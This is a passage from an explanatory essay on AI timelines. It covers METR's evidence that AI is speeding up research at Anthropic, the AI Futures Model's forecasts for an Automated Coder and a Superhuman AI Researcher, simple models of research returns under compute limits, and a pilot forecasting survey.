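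The general capability indexes also didn't show the same acceleration as the loss. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR's hypothesis that models differ in how well they use the extra text they write while working on a problem. If so, a base model could get much better at prediction without an equal gain in the finished system's scores. This is another reason not to take a sevenfold acceleration in loss as an equal acceleration in AI progress. METR offered the hypothesis in a research note that received less review than its usual reports.

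### How the AI Futures Model reaches its dates

The AI Futures Project has turned the argument about automated research into a quantitative forecast. Its AI Futures Model has three milestones that matter here:

- an Automated Coder, at which point an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering
- a Superhuman AI Researcher, at which point it would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers in the world without AI
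- Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and could automate all white-collar work

The model gets from one to the next through a loop. Better AI automates more of the coding, so researchers can run more experiments. It also has better research taste, so researchers learn more from each experiment. The resulting discoveries raise effective compute, a measure that combines the computing used in training with the efficiency of the algorithms, and higher effective compute makes AI better still. By the time the model reaches an Automated Coder, research taste is the main human contribution left to automate, which is why the authors pay so much attention to it.

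The model originally used METR's time horizons to estimate when an Automated Coder would arrive. By August 2026 the authors had added AI companies' revenue and their preferred measure, coding uplift, which is the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the authors, put the uplift at 2. He estimated that the amount above 1 was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of about 20. On these estimates, the amount above 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so an Automated Coder would arrive around May 2028.

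That date depends heavily on the inputs. Anthropic's employees had estimated their own uplift at 4 in April, and the authors calculated a doubling time of about 3.5 months from the company's surveys. Those figures would give a date around January 2027. Employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them, as the authors acknowledge, but nobody knows by how much.

None of these inputs is a result in mathematics. Mathematics enters at most indirectly, because capability is also expressed on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which includes some mathematics benchmarks. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would therefore hardly change the model's output. This is a sensible choice for forecasting how soon AI will automate AI research, since data on programmers and researchers at AI companies bears much more directly on that question than a theorem does.

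The authors' dates moved a long way within a year:

| When | Forecast |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder in late 2029 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder in mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| August 2026 | 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher probably in 2027 (all the authors) |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives faster growth in METR's time horizons as one reason for the April revision. Kokotajlo was also impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 and lowered his estimate of the 80%-success time horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to one. This second change was a matter of judgement and moved the date without new evidence about the growth rate.

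In November, Lifland and colleagues also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. METR's report about Anthropic had contradicted their model. In August, the model's most aggressive version had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7 in November. That is a surprise of more than 4.6 bits, nearly as large as the superforecasters' surprise when AI won olympiad gold.

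In AI 2027, a scenario published by the same group, AI takes over AI research during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) had previously found, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to 75%. METR's estimate, by contrast, implied that the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario.

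Lifland and colleagues used several methods to estimate when the Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive. Extending the recent trend in research taste gave July or September 2027, extending the trend in labour uplift gave mid-2028, and filtering their full model for runs that matched METR's estimate gave February 2027. Several of the methods rely on METR's report or on Anthropic's data about itself, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. If nostalgebraist is right about the cause of Anthropic's acceleration, several of the dates are too early for the same reason.

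### Experiments, computing power and returns to research

The main objection to this argument is that AI research needs experiments, and experiments need chips. A thousand brilliant AI researchers sharing one small computer would spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its Anthropic report, estimates how much extra labour a doubling of progress requires. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from the fact that better algorithms are only one source of progress, along with more computing for training. If each contributes half and the growth of computing stays the same, progress in algorithms has to triple for the total to double, because (3 + 1) / 2 = 2. She then assumes that labour and experiment computing are equally important:

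progress in algorithms = constant × √(labour × computing for experiments)

If computing power is fixed, tripling progress takes nine times as much labour. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra gives a range of four to nine times. She thinks the figure is now nearer ten, because researchers have already found the easier improvements. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, but both numbers are rough, so the similarity between them is only weak confirmation.

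Whether AI can then keep accelerating its own progress depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Let *A* be the efficiency of the algorithms, *L* the research labour, and *C* the computing available for experiments. In a simple model, *A* grows at the rate

*g* = *k* × √(*L* × *C*) / *A*ᵇ,

where *k* is a constant and *b* measures how much harder new ideas become as *A* rises. Suppose that AI does all the research, that the supply of AI labour rises in proportion to *A*, and that *C* is fixed. Then *g* is proportional to *A* raised to the power ½ − *b*. If *b* is below ½, each doubling of *A* comes faster than the last. If *b* is above ½, progress continues but slows down. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

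| *b* | Each doubling compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 13% shorter | 35 months |
| 0.5 | The same | 60 months |
| 0.7 | 15% longer | 121 months |

Ten doublings make algorithms about a thousand times as efficient, so even the slowest case would be a big change. In the fastest case, the formula gives infinite efficiency after 46 months. That is impossible, so some other limit would have to slow the growth before then.

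The usual reply to the objection about chips is that better algorithms save computing power. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says gains in computing efficiency seem to be a very large part of the acceleration. If an experiment that needed 1,000 chips last year needs 500 now, the same data centre can run twice as many. In the model, effective computing for experiments would then also rise with *A*, and *g* would be proportional to *A* raised to the power 1 − *b*. With *b* at 0.7, each doubling would be faster than the last instead of slower, and ten doublings would take 28 months instead of 121.

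This reply works best for experiments that researchers can do on small models. Some questions need a full-sized training run, and a more efficient algorithm doesn't help much if its benefits appear only in runs larger than anyone can afford. Davidson accepts that such algorithms make runaway progress less likely, but guesses that the effect is small given how AI companies probably measure their progress. He wants the companies to publish the data that would settle the question.

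The square-root formula may also overstate how much extra labour helps. It implies that 100 times the labour always gives ten times the progress, however few chips there are, but a shortage of chips may limit progress. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, says that the results from Anthropic count against the most extreme version of this objection, in which extra labour barely helps unless computing also grows faster. Progress there roughly doubled although the growth of training computing did not speed up. But a doubling is too small to test the view he finds more plausible, that a shortage of computing would cap progress at several times today's pace.

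According to Davidson, METR didn't expect a significant bottleneck in the next 12 months, though it wasn't confident, and Anthropic redacted the analysis of several specific bottlenecks. He concludes that METR's report is strong evidence for shorter timelines but only moderate evidence that progress would keep accelerating after AI had taken over the research. This is reasonable because the first conclusion requires AI to have made research a few times faster, while the second depends on *b* and on whether there is a ceiling, and two years of data from one company can't establish either.

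### A pilot survey on acceleration

In 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters about a much larger acceleration, to at least three times the earlier rate of progress. They estimated the chance that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%.

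The survey also asked how the forecasts would change if AI reached certain milestones. If AI outperformed people at open-ended research projects lasting a month, the experts' median would be 20.5% and the superforecasters' would more than double to 18%, so the two groups would almost agree. Results on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that take about a day, would change the forecasts little, because many participants already expected AI to surpass people on them by 2027. The experts thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not if a panel agreed that AI could replace human researchers, but some superforecasters were much more sceptical.

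With so few participants, one or two different answers could shift these medians noticeably, and METR warns that some participants seem to have understood the definitions differently. The doubling at Anthropic is also below the survey's threshold and concerns one company's benchmark scores, not effective compute. The survey is still useful for the kind of evidence it identified. None of the milestones was a mathematical proof, and the one that brought the two groups' views together was month-long research projects, which METR's time horizons and OpenAI's internal figures can track.

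### From better AI to general ability

A company that fully automated its AI research could improve its AI very quickly, but it would not have AGI immediately, because the AI would still have to learn everything else. Automated researchers could help by building simulators, collecting examples and designing better ways to score office work, and they might invent methods that need far less practice. But they could not speed up feedback that depends on real events, such as finding out whether the plan for a couple's wedding was good.

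The delay would depend on the definition of AGI. Lifland and colleagues expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, but the low end of their estimate is a 35% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. HLMI would probably take longer still, because it also includes physical work. Participants in the pilot survey also disagreed about this step. Experts generally assumed that a threefold acceleration would mean AGI, while superforecasters were split.

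People could also decide to slow down, though the November forecasts assume that they won't do so substantially. Pachocki has proposed that companies adopt limits based partly on pretraining loss, and pause at each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wants to prevent AI from improving itself without human oversight, but warns that a limit on loss could push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which the limit would not cover.
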